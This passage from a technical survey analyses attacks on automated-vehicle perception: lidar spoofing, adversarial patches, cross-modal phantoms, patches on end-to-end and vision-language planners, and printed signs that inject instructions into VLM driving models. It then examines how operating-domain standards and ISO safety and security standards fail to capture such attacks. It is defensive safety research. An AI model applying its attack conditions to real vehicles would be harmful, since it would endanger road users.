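| Sensor fusion | The spoofed sensor outweighs the others | The blinded sensor outweighs the others, or all of them miss the object |
| Duration | Long enough for the tracker to confirm the object | Almost every frame until the car can no longer stop |
| Distance | Close, or on a course that seems to bring it close | Hidden until the car is within its braking distance |
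| Last check | A driver overrides the braking | Emergency braking or a driver stops the car |

### A false obstacle

A lidar spoofer might add a stationary vehicle to the lane ahead while the camera still records an empty road. The car brakes for the false vehicle only if the fusion software gives the lidar more weight than the camera, the tracker confirms the vehicle over several scans, and the planner calculates that it is close enough to brake for.

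To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car has to slow down at a rate of

a = v² / (2d)

Stopping from 50 km/h for an obstacle 60 metres ahead takes a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², which is ordinary braking. At 20 metres it takes 4.8 m/s², which would surprise a driver following closely. A dangerous false obstacle therefore has to appear nearby, where lidar spoofing is hardest because the point cloud is dense and the false points have to match a lot of detail. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to add objects within five metres of a modern lidar with a robust detector.

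They consider a moving false vehicle at medium range more practical, because the prediction module extends its path into the future. If a false car in the next lane shifts 30 centimetres sideways with each scan, at ten scans a second, it appears to move towards the real car's lane at 3 m/s. The software would predict that it will reach that lane in just over a second, and the planner might brake hard for a vehicle still far away.

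Under the survey's rules, an error that affects some frames can disturb tracking, but an error must be present in every frame to mislead prediction. Complete driving systems also filter such errors. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's track before predicting its path and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Earlier researchers attacked its neural predictor, which Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings.

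A driver can override needless braking, but at 4.8 m/s² the car loses 17 km/h in the first second, before most people react. If a robotaxi stops for a false obstacle, a remote operator can check the camera images and help it continue. This limits the delay but comes too late to prevent a collision with a car behind.

### A missing obstacle

Suppose an attack hides a stationary lorry. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If its detector would normally detect the lorry at 60 metres, the attack has to keep it hidden for 46 metres, which takes 3.3 seconds, or 66 images at twenty images a second.

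The tracker's tolerance for missed detections makes it harder to hide an object. If the tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row, and the images are independent, an attack that hides the lorry in 90% of images still lets the tracker confirm it in time on about 6% of approaches. That rises to 73% if the attack hides the lorry in 70% of images, and to more than 99% if it does so in 50%. Under the same assumptions, an attack that makes a false lorry appear in only half of the images would get it confirmed within one second about 79% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because consecutive images resemble each other, but they show why Zhang and colleagues do not count an attack as continuous if it succeeds in less than 90% of frames.

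An attacker may not have to hide the object. Many trackers treat a change of type as a sign of a different object. Zhang and colleagues altered recorded driving data so that the detector labelled a nearby car "motorcycle" for half a second. Although the detector found the vehicle throughout, the tracker dropped its history and started a new track, which was too short for a prediction. In another test on recorded data, they delayed the lidar by one second, and the fused result missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both tests were digital demonstrations on a few scenes, so they give no success rate.

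Automatic emergency braking can still stop the car if it uses a sensor that the attack does not reach. If it relies on radar, for example, a patch that hides the lorry from the camera leaves the radar echo intact. It adds much less protection if it uses the same camera and detector as the driving assistant. A map does not help, because it does not show parked lorries.

### The fusion dilemma

Designers combine a camera and a lidar in two main ways. In late fusion, the software detects objects separately in the image and the point cloud, projects each lidar box onto the image, and pairs it with a camera box if

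shared area / total area covered by the two boxes > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the designers. In early fusion, the software attaches image information to each lidar point, and a single network then searches the combined data for objects.

With late fusion, somebody has to decide what the car does about a box without a partner. Either choice gives an attacker an opening.

| Rule for braking | Attack adds a false obstacle to one sensor | Attack hides a real obstacle from one sensor |
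|---|---|---|
| Either sensor's report is enough | The car brakes for nothing | The car brakes correctly |
| Both sensors must agree | The car correctly drives on | The car does not brake |

The choice also matters when there is no attacker. If each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles, a car that brakes on either report misses 0.01% of them, while a car that waits for agreement misses about 2%. This is another reason for the "better safe than sorry" policy that probably made a Tesla slow for a projected pedestrian. Early fusion does not avoid the trade-off, because the network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, and only tests with conflicting inputs show those weights.

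A car with a camera, lidar and radar can accept an obstacle when any two of them detect it. One spoofed sensor can then neither stop the car nor hide an obstacle, as long as the other two are correct. If each sensor independently misses 1% of obstacles, the car misses only about 0.03%. In practice, the three sensors rarely detect an obstacle equally well. A camera records little on a dark road and pedestrians reflect radar weakly, so at night the lidar may be the only sensor that clearly detects a pedestrian. Attackers can also add or hide objects in radar data, but in the survey's graphs, radar spoofing leads to braking or a collision only in a car that relies on radar alone.

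The table also leaves out time. While its sensors disagree, a car can slow down instead of braking fully or not at all. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 14 metres to 5, which gives the second sensor longer to find a real obstacle. An attacker could still cause slowdowns, but these are much less dangerous than emergency stops.

Researchers have rarely tested how well real fusion software copes with attacks. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only four had been evaluated against a system with fusion. The small automated vehicle that crashed under lidar spoofing detected obstacles with lidar alone, so its crash did not test fusion either. In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found a similar gap in 48 studies, only six of which attacked the fusion stage. Papers that recommended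 fusion as a defence often gave no evidence that it would stop the attack they described.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

An attacker can get around late fusion with only a lidar spoofer. A box in a camera image gives an object's direction and apparent size but not its distance, so it fits anything inside a frustum, a wedge that widens away from the lens. In the frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, the spoofer adds false points in the same direction as a real vehicle but at another distance. The camera's box around the real vehicle then appears to confirm the false vehicle.

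The pairing rule limits how far apart the false and real vehicles can be. For two vehicles of equal size, one behind the other at distances d₁ and d₂, the overlap of their boxes is (d₁/d₂)². If τ is 0.5, the false vehicle can be up to 29% closer than the real one, so a real car at 40 metres could confirm a false one at 29 metres. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the attack worked on all eight perception algorithms tested, with and without a camera, and needed no knowledge of their internals. It lists two collections of recorded driving data as the test material, so the rates describe altered recordings, not lasers aimed at cars in traffic.

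In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested a different method physically, using 3D-printed objects whose shape misleads the camera and the lidar together. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports that the objects evaded every fusion-based detector tested. Because one object produces both errors, the attacker does not have to coordinate two signals. But someone has to leave the object in the road, and it has to stay undetected as the car approaches and the lidar records its shape in more detail. Another physical-object attack, described by Zhang and colleagues, worked at distances down to five metres on some lidars but weakened as the object came closer.

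The newest proposal would make both sensors report an object that does not exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) describe an infrared projector that shows the camera a car or pedestrian, while a second device adds a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. They simulated the effect in 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and lidar recordings, without building either device. They inserted a picture and a point cluster into each scene, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the recording car. The detector reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

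The false objects came from real cars and pedestrians in other recorded scenes, so a good detector should report them. The result confirms that fusion has no defence against perfectly matching data, but it does not show that an attacker could produce such data. The detector was also based on PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar alone, and the overall rate does not show how much the false picture contributed.

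In a physical version of the attack, both signals would have to arrive within the same fusion cycle. A lidar of the type used for KITTI takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, so the attacker would have to correct both illusions continuously. The attacker would also have to estimate how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other on the car. Sunlight, infrared filters and newer lidars would hinder the attack, as they hinder attacks on a single sensor. Khan and Hasan leave a physical test to later work.

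### Planners that choose a path from images

End-to-end driving models produce no separate list of objects for a tracker or a fusion rule to check. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent models that share a design. The network converts the camera images into an internal overhead view, scores each path in a fixed set of candidates, and outputs the highest-scoring path. The sets in the three GTRS models contain 4,096 to 16,384 paths.

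The set already contains some dangerous paths, so the attacker only has to raise the score of one of them above that of the safe choice. The difference between the two scores is often small. The team computed a patch with full access to each model, using an objective that rewards driving fast straight ahead, drifting sideways and braking suddenly. They then pasted the patch digitally onto nearby vehicles in recorded scenes, where it covered half of the box around the vehicle.

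On one driving log, the patch raised the share of scenes with a planned collision from between 8% and 17% to between 25% and 33%, depending on the model. All these rates are multiples of one twelfth, so the log probably contains about a dozen scenes, and each extra collision adds eight percentage points. The results over all the driving logs in the evaluation are more reliable:

| Model | Collisions without a patch | With a random pattern | With the computed patch |
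|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

The patch clearly harms DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, while the other two models change by only one or two percentage points. The paper reports a 100% attack success rate for all four models on the single log, but a random pattern also reached 100% on two of them, so the collision rate is the better measure.

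The same models did much worse, with collision rates of 26% to 51%, when the team directly altered the pixels of the front camera's image. An attacker would need access to the car's camera feed to do this, and could then compute a new change for every image. A printed patch stays the same from scene to scene, which probably explains most of the difference.

None of the four models checks the chosen path afterwards. Some GTRS models score collision risk, but from the same internal view that the patch has corrupted. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a separate safety filter. If the filter compared the path with lidar detections, it would bring back an independent sensor, but also the fusion dilemma. The tests scored planned paths in recorded scenes, so they do not show whether a car would recover a moment later.

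### Steering a car from the vehicle ahead

*Beyond Crash* tests a longer-lasting effect, using an attacker's vehicle that drives in front of the target and shows patches on a rear screen. Each patch pushes the target's steering towards one of five directions. A camera on the attacker's vehicle records how the target responds, and software switches to another patch when the target strays from the attacker's route. A pattern that works continuously also gets round the steering limit that makes a single misread image harmless.

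In the CARLA simulator, the system led the target to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. The success rate fell from 25 of 26 runs on routes with one junction to 20 of 26 on routes with three, because the target repeatedly tries to return to its own route. In a separate test of 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in two with heavy rain, which blurred the patch, and in one with a cloudy sunset, when reflections changed the patch's colours.

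The physical test was much smaller. The target was a DonkeyCar, a toy-sized research vehicle with one camera, and the attacking car carried a phone as its screen. The cars drove in two indoor settings, with the target under a constant instruction to go straight. Without a patch, the target steered an average of 1.4 degrees to the right in one setting and 0.3 degrees in the other. It steered an average of 20.5 degrees to the left with the patch for a left turn, and 13.1 and 10.0 degrees to the right with the patches for a right turn.

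These results show that a screen on a moving vehicle can control the direction of a real camera-based robot for several seconds. They do not show that it can divert a passenger car to another destination, since the robot had no destination of its own, drove without traffic, and lacked lane-keeping checks and a second type of sensor. A passenger or operator who compared the route with a map could also notice the diversion.

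### Driving models that use language

In some newer research systems, a vision-language model describes the scene in words and recommends an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard is meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier. The team computed the patches by querying a model about 6,000 times, without access to its parameters.

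The three models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The attack also reduced the share of frames in which Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian when describing the scene from 92% to 21%, and for LeapVAD from 95% to 48%. LeapVAD's module for picking out critical objects may have helped, but the model still gave dangerous advice in 68% of frames at the crossing.

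Two features of the experiment weaken these figures. The team did not compare the patch with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern, so part of the effect may come from any unusual picture beside the road. The reported duration also seems too long for the motorway scenario. The patches worked from roughly 5 to 30 metres, a distance a car at 85 km/h covers in about 1.1 seconds, yet the average attack there lasted around seven consecutive frames taken half a second apart, or about three seconds. The durations are more plausible at 30 km/h. In both scenarios, the rates count recommendations rather than crashes.

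### Signs that give orders

A model that can read text may also follow instructions in it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text on a sign in the scene can override a driving model's own judgement. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through material it processes, not from its user. Unlike an adversarial patch, the sign is legible to anyone. The team used a search method to choose its wording and appearance, and the wording mattered more.

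Their driving test used DriveLM, a method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about the road. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, signs optimised on one set of street images produced the attacker's chosen command in 82% of new images, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate was 51%, but the model gave the same command in 33% of images without a sign. Some plain signs failed. In one example, the model read an instruction to go ahead but still stopped for pedestrians.

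The team then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle. Another robot blocked the vehicle's path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model's command was to go ahead.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking robot | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o described the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then recommended driving on because the sign indicated that this was safe. The detection was correct and the error was in the reasoning, so a better camera or object detector would not have prevented it. A lidar-based emergency brake might have, because it does not read signs.

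These are percentages of photographs, not of collisions. The comparison photographs contained no sign, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from the order itself and how much from the presence of printed text. The team used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without special training for driving. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) presents the attack as a possible threat to self-driving cars, but the experiments did not include one.

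Telling a model to ignore all text would create the opposite problem, because drivers have to obey temporary signs and people directing traffic. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates both errors with edited pictures of real streets. An unprotected vision-language planner turned right because of an advertisement, and in another scene it drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. With a framework that first judges whether text is relevant to driving, the planner ignored the advertisement and continued straight. Burbano and colleagues point out that checking who wrote an instruction works in a household with known members but not on a public street, where a stranger holding a sign may be a road worker.

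## What operating-domain descriptions leave out

Many of the attacks so far worked in weather and light, and on types of road, that an ordinary list of operating conditions would allow. The standards behind these lists are detailed enough to check, entry by entry, what an attack changes.

### The entries in the standards

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883. BSI is the British Standards Institution. Its specification informed ISO 34503, the international standard of 2023, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025). PAS 1883 breaks scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements down into these entries:

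| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Road and lanes | Road type and speed limit, curves, slopes, number and width of lanes, lane markings, direction of travel |
| Signs | Information, regulatory or warning; variable or uniform; full-time or temporary |
| Road surface | Material; cracks, potholes, ruts and swells; ice, snow, water, mirage and contamination |
| Structures and zones | Junctions, tunnels, bridges, crossings, buildings, street lights, vegetation, road works, school zones |
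| Weather and air | Wind, rain, snow, fog, sand, smoke, volcanic ash |
| Light | Day, low light or night; height and direction of the sun; cloud; artificial light |
| Connectivity | Radio links to other vehicles and infrastructure, satellite positioning |
| Moving things | Density and flow of traffic, types of road user, special vehicles, the car's own speed |

Some entries have thresholds, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour for light rain and more than 2,000 lux for daytime. ISO 34503 uses almost the same headings but gives air temperature its own entry.

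In March 2025, BSI withdrew the 2020 text of *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* and replaced it with a guide to the ISO standard. The guide's scope mentions new attributes for only two subjects, the type of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. ISO still lists the 2023 edition of its standard as the published one. *OpenODD* (2025), from ASAM, an industry association for measurement and automation standards, adds a common data format so that software can exchange these descriptions. None of these additions concerns tampering.

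Users may add their own entries to the ISO list. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), for example, uses part of the list to describe driving scenes but had to extend that part to capture complex situations. ISO's 2022 draft requires anyone who adds an attribute to provide an objective way to measure it.

### Four scenes with and without an attack

The table uses the vocabulary of PAS 1883 to describe four scenes modelled on the experiments. The middle two columns describe each scene as a person at the roadside would. The last column shows what the car would record if the attack worked.

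| Attack | Observer, before the attack | Observer, during the attack | The car, during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black tape on a 35 mph sign | Day, dry asphalt, permanent regulatory sign | The same | The same, with a limit of 85 mph |
| Dirty-looking patch across a lane | Day, dry asphalt, clear lane markings | The same, or surface contamination added | Clear lane markings, in the wrong place |
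| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Night, dry asphalt, no pedestrians | The same, or artificial light added | A pedestrian on the road |
| Laser aimed at a lidar | Dry asphalt, a pedestrian beside the lane | The same | No pedestrian |

Neither the tape nor the laser changes any entry in an operating-domain description. The taped sign is still a regulatory sign, and the true speed limit is still 35 mph. The laser is artificial light, but an observer can't see it. PAS 1883 does mention interference from roadside emitters, but only for communication and positioning signals.

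Operating-domain descriptions partly cover the other two attacks. PAS 1883 gives leaves, oil, mud and rocks as examples of surface contamination, and a careful observer might put the dirty patch in the same group. A carmaker could then forbid automated driving on contaminated surfaces, but leaves and mud are common, and the entry wouldn't distinguish the patch from a harmless smear of mud. The entry for artificial light has the same weakness, because it also covers street lamps and oncoming headlights.

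PAS 1883 includes mirage, a natural illusion, because reflections from the road surface can affect the sensors. An operating-domain list can evidently include a perception hazard when it is common and has a name.

The last column matters because the car has to monitor its own operating conditions. Under the ISO draft, the car compares the conditions it perceives with its operational design domain (ODD) and prepares to stop or hand over when it is about to leave that domain. An attack that hides a pedestrian makes the road look emptier, so the car still passes this check. A projected pedestrian doesn't affect the check in a city robotaxi, whose domain includes pedestrians, but could make a motorway system hand over control unnecessarily. A false speed limit of 85 mph might look implausible on a minor road, but a false limit of 45 mph would not.

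### Same description, different result

The scenes support a simple argument. Let x be everything the car's sensors receive during one approach, and let a(x) be the list of attribute values that describes it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) similarly treats an ODD specification as a function that returns true or false for a set of attribute values. Let W(x) be 1 if perception works and 0 if it fails.

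Take x as the approach to the clean speed limit sign and x′ as the approach to the taped one. Then

a(x) = a(x′), but W(x) = 1 and W(x′) = 0

Unless the description changes, no rule r can predict from it alone whether perception works, so that W(x) = r(a(x)) for every input. Since x and x′ have the same description, r must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

The argument also covers the dirty patch if the observer records surface contamination. The patch and an ordinary smear of mud then get the same entry, even though the car keeps its lane on the mud. A finer description would separate this pair, but it would need to separate every such pair before it could predict failures.

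The way a maker writes the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't help exclude these attacks either. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything not explicitly excluded, from restrictive ones, which include only what they list. A sign altered with tape falls inside a permissive definition because nothing excludes tape, and inside a restrictive one because it is still a regulatory sign, which the definition lists. A maker could read the restrictive definition so strictly that any unlisted detail puts the car outside its domain, but every real street has unlisted details, so the car could never drive.

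The argument needs only one pair of inputs, so it doesn't show how often perception fails. Perception could fail on one in ten inputs with a given description, or one in a billion. The pair doesn't have to involve an attack. When Tsuruoka and colleagues drove a Toyota Yaris towards an unaltered sign 20 times, the car missed the sign once, and the description would have been the same for all 20 runs.

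An attack lets someone cause misses deliberately. An isolated miss could come from glare, vibration or an unlucky image, and the next run will probably succeed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, two printed patterns hid a STOP sign from one car in all six runs. Those misses had an identifiable cause, and someone could put the same patterns back the next day.

### What 30,000 successful passes prove

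A carmaker might answer that it has tested the car on real signs. Suppose its cars pass 30,000 signs on ordinary roads without misreading one. If the true failure rate per pass is p and the passes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^30,000

If a system passes about 30,000 tests without a failure, its maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test series. Showing a rate below one in a million in the same way would take about three million clean passes.

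The result applies to passes like those in the test. Let q be the share of passes on which somebody has altered the sign, pₙ the failure rate on ordinary signs and pₐ the failure rate on altered ones. The overall rate is

(1 − q) × pₙ + q × pₐ

The test included no altered signs, so its data put a limit on pₙ but give no information about pₐ or q. Three million more such passes would tighten that limit but leave pₐ and q unknown. For a driver approaching an altered sign, only pₐ matters, and it could be close to 100%.

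A long test on ordinary roads will include some signs with dirt, graffiti or stickers on them, but those marks are not chosen to fool the car. Suppose a car passes about 30,000 signs in a test, 1% of them have random marks, and one such mark in a million makes the detector fail. The test would include about 300 marked signs and have roughly a 0.03% chance of meeting a harmful one. An attacker with a copy of a similar model can compute a harmful pattern, so the rarity of such patterns among random marks offers little protection.

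The limit is also weaker if the cars passed the same signs repeatedly. If they passed 300 signs 100 times each, the test shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of signs cause trouble.

Sorting the test by ODD attributes does not fill the gap. ISO requires makers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. Four road types, three levels of light, three of cloud and three of rain make 108 combinations. If the 30,000 passes are spread evenly, each combination gets about 278, enough to put an upper limit of about 1.1% on its failure rate. The coverage report would be complete even if the data included no taped signs.

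### The missing factors

The attacks depend on properties of the scene or the signal that have no entry of their own.

| Missing factor | A result that depends on it | Closest entry in PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Local pattern | Two printed patterns hid a STOP sign from a production car | Type of sign |
| Physical depth | A Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the tarmac | Type of road user |
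| Duration | A Tesla stopped for a stop sign shown for half a second | Full-time or temporary sign |
| Invisible light | An infrared laser made classifiers misread a speed limit sign | Illumination in lux |
| Pulse timing | Laser pulses hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a moving car | Interference with radio links or positioning |
| Context | A number in a lottery advertisement appeared as a speed limit | Buildings and street furniture |

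Most of the listed attributes describe conditions that people notice and that change slowly. PAS 1883 recommends averaging wind speed over two to ten minutes, and even a gust is a three-second average. The ISO draft gives two minutes of heavy rain as an example limit. A phantom image can last just half a second, and a lidar measures distances from delays of a few dozen to a few hundred nanoseconds. These averages are reasonable for weather, but they cannot capture a signal that appears and disappears between two readings.

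The choice of units has a similar effect for light. PAS 1883 warns in its notes on fog and dust that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at wavelengths people can see. It has no such warning for illumination, although it measures illumination in lux, which barely counts infrared light.

Several of these gaps could be closed with new attributes, because somebody could measure them:

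- Depth is measurable with lidar, a second camera or the movement between images.
- A car can record how long a sign has been visible, although variable motorway signs also change for good reasons.
- An infrared sensor could measure invisible light.
- A lidar could count pulses that arrive when it expects none.

Deciding whether a stop sign belongs to the road or to an advertisement is harder. A map can list the permanent signs, but it won't include the temporary ones at road works. Software can make the decision instead, but it can make mistakes of its own.

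The effect of a local pattern depends on the software as well as on the scene. The false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, seldom fooled any detector other than the one it was computed for. Even a complete description of the pattern would not be enough to tell whether it would fool a particular car. An operating-domain entry called "adversarial pattern" would have to name the perception model, and a software update could make the entry wrong.

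The infrared results have a milder version of this problem, because they depend on whether the camera has an infrared filter. This doesn't change from drive to drive, so a maker can document it. The filter could be listed under the "operational design conditions" in an annex to ISO 34503, which add aspects inside the vehicle to the ODD.

### False detections without an attacker

Some of the same errors occur without an attack. The Mobileye device displayed one number that the lottery advertiser had printed, and standard detectors draw pedestrian boxes around people in ordinary advertisements. A bus advertisement showing a person poses much the same problem for these detectors as a projected pedestrian.

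Lidars and radars can also detect phantom objects without an attack, because windows and other surfaces can reflect a pulse much as the roadside mirrors did. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists these multipath reflections as environmental faults, along with light scattered by airborne particles and dirt on a radar's cover.

The research models in the attack studies also made errors in control runs, missing unaltered signs and straying from the human driver's course on unaltered roads. These models are less reliable than production systems, so their error rates cannot be applied to cars on the road.

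Even without an attacker, a window or a bus advertisement can make a driving system respond differently to two scenes that fit the same operating-domain description. A maker therefore cannot leave the whole problem to its security team. The studies don't give a rate for such cases per thousand kilometres of driving, and the systems tested include old devices and research models.

### Conditions that do limit attacks

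ODD attributes offer some protection against attackers, because some attacks work only under conditions that the lists describe. Light is the clearest example. The Tesla experiments with projected pedestrians and lane lines took place at night. The outdoor "daytime" test of the infrared laser took place at about 980 lux, which is low light by the thresholds in PAS 1883. The retroreflective patch on a stop sign worked only below about 900 lux. A car restricted to light above 2,000 lux would avoid all of these conditions, but it could not drive at dusk or through most tunnels.

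It would still be open to other attacks. The retroreflective patch on a speed limit sign worked at up to 4,000 lux. The false stop sign on the posters by Ma and colleagues worked best in sunshine, and the attack that uses stripes of sunlight needs it. PAS 1883 is unusually useful for the stripes because it lists cloud cover, the height of the sun and its direction relative to the car. A maker could use these entries to work out when a given stretch of road is exposed.

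Restrictions meant to keep a car safe can help an attacker. In the *Beyond Crash* simulations, heavy rain blurred the patches on the vehicle ahead and made the attack fail. Many operating domains exclude heavy rain because it also blurs genuine objects, so the car drives in conditions where a patch is easier to read.

The lists have no entry for distance or viewing angle, which limit where a patch works, and road layout affects both. Ten metres before a sign, a camera that will pass three metres to the side of it sees it at an angle of about 17 degrees. From the next lane, 3.7 metres farther to the side, the angle is about 34 degrees. A patch that stops working at steep angles might fool cars in the near lane but not in the far one. The description would be the same for both, because it lists the number and width of the lanes but not which lane the car is in.

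### Was the description meant to do this?

Defenders of the standards can reply, largely correctly, that an ODD was never meant to list attackers. ISO separates the ODD, which states operating conditions, from scenarios, which add events, triggers and the behaviour of other road users. An attacker with tape fits better into a scenario. ISO also states that no practical definition will cover everything a car meets in the area where it operates.

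The reply holds for the standard itself but not for every use of it. The paired scenes show that a car inside its ODD can still misperceive the road. A reader could easily assume otherwise from ISO's introduction, which describes the ODD as the conditions within which a system can drive safely. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a related objection to limiting safety to defined conditions. Without a driver, the automated system itself has to keep the car inside them.

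Another reply is that nobody could list every pattern. A patch of 30 by 30 black or white squares has 2^900 possible designs, almost all of them harmless. The problem is older than adversarial patches. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that the distribution of inputs in an ODD can be specified only in part. It counts neural networks' ability to work without a full specification as a strength, because engineers use them for tasks that nobody can specify in detail. This argument is convincing for patterns and mostly convincing for context, but it is a poor reason to leave out depth, duration or infrared light, each of which can be described with one measurement.

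Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, point out that the operational design domain (ODD) often has no complete formal definition and exists only implicitly in the data that engineers collected. If those data contain no taped signs, no written list or training example shows how the network should handle one.

Many engineers would therefore rely on checks while the car is driving. A monitor that only compares weather, light and road type with the ODD doesn't help, because an attack doesn't change those values. The monitor has to test the perception result itself, for example against another sensor or earlier images. Cheng et al. stress that the time this test takes is crucial, and use a system with ten images a second as their example.

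The time a monitor has to notice an error depends on how far away the obstacle is. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between images and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If perception loses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the monitor has about 1.15 seconds, or 11 images, to notice. At 20 metres it has 0.43 seconds, or four images. A monitor that waits for several suspicious images to avoid false alarms may use up most of this time. The checks described in earlier sections also cover only one kind of error each. GhostBusters, for instance, examines only signs, and the mirror filter examines only added objects. Runtime checks can provide much of the protection, but a manufacturer would need several of them, and each would add false alarms.

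### ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434

The remaining reply is that deliberate manipulation belongs to security engineering. Two standards divide the work, and these attacks fall partly under each.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise in a car with no fault, because the specification has a gap or the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. A camera system misreading a sign is one example. The standard explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. An overview in its introduction lists attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities under ISO/SAE 21434, and the influence of the surroundings, such as weather, other road users and passive infrastructure, under ISO 21448.

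ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat. A vulnerability is a weakness that such actions can exploit, and a weakness can be any characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour. By these definitions, a sign detector that a strip of tape can fool has a vulnerability, even if nobody touches the car's computers. Whether an input counts as an attack then depends on the intention behind it.

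| What the sensor receives | Without intent (ISO 21448) | With intent (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 that resembles an 8 | Worn or dirty sign | Tape on the sign |
| A reflected object in lidar data | Shop window | Mirror placed at a junction |
| A number that resembles a speed limit | Lottery advertisement | Altered advertisement |
| A bright stripe on a shaded road | Gap in a fence | Cover with openings |

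The car has to respond the same way to both cases in each row, and the same countermeasure often works for both. A map with the correct speed limit contradicts a false 85 mph reading whether tape or dirt caused it. If separate teams work on the two standards, each may assume the other has dealt with the sign.

It isn't always clear which standard covers an attack. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road participants, and graffiti on signs is foreseeable. On one reading, a teenager's sticker falls under ISO 21448 and an optimised patch under ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard. On another, both fall under ISO/SAE 21434 because both are deliberate. The choice matters mainly if the maker wouldn't otherwise test for stickers.

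ISO/SAE 21434 also gives little direct help with a patch on a sign. It sets out how to manage cybersecurity risk without prescribing particular technologies. It covers only the vehicle's electronics, so the condition of the sign remains a matter for the road authority. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) notes that the standard does not cover specific attacks and proposes examining them with the ISO 21448 process instead. Engineers would start from the specified function, work out which hazards arise when an attacker compromises a sensor, and change the design or the sensor requirements. This treats a spoofed lidar much like one that performs badly in fog.

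The proposal makes sense because the process covers what the car does when a sensor is wrong, whatever the cause. Its weak point is probability. Engineers can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, but an attacker chooses the time and place. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of DNN Limitations in AD* (2026) also connects the two fields, using a list of neural network weaknesses that lead to both safety and security risks. It groups rare, novel and adversarial inputs together under poor generalisation.

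The standards may still move closer together. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, a guidance document for Levels 3 and 4, includes cybersecurity considerations alongside design and testing, and ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision. For now, a maker that wants to assess a patch attack under ISO/SAE 21434 has to rate both the harm it could cause and how easily someone could carry it out. Laboratory results help rate the harm, but the ease of an attack also depends on the car, the road and the attacker's knowledge.

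## How likely such attacks are on public roads

An attack on perception is a practical risk if it works on the cars now in traffic and someone prefers it to easier ways of doing the same damage. Researchers have used experiments to answer much of the question of whether these attacks work. Whether anyone would choose one depends on motives and costs, which researchers have mostly debated rather than measured.

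### What works on current cars

The table compares the main types of attack. The studies don't measure how long an attacker would have to stay at the scene, so that column is inferred from how each attack works.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Equipment | Time on site | Visible to people | Depends on | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed patch or poster | A public model similar to the car's | Printer | Short visit | Yes, but often looks like graffiti or art | Distance, angle, the car's detector | Production cars in motion showed false signs |
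| Tape on a digit | None | Tape | Short visit | Yes, looks like damage | Camera generation | 2016 production car sped up |
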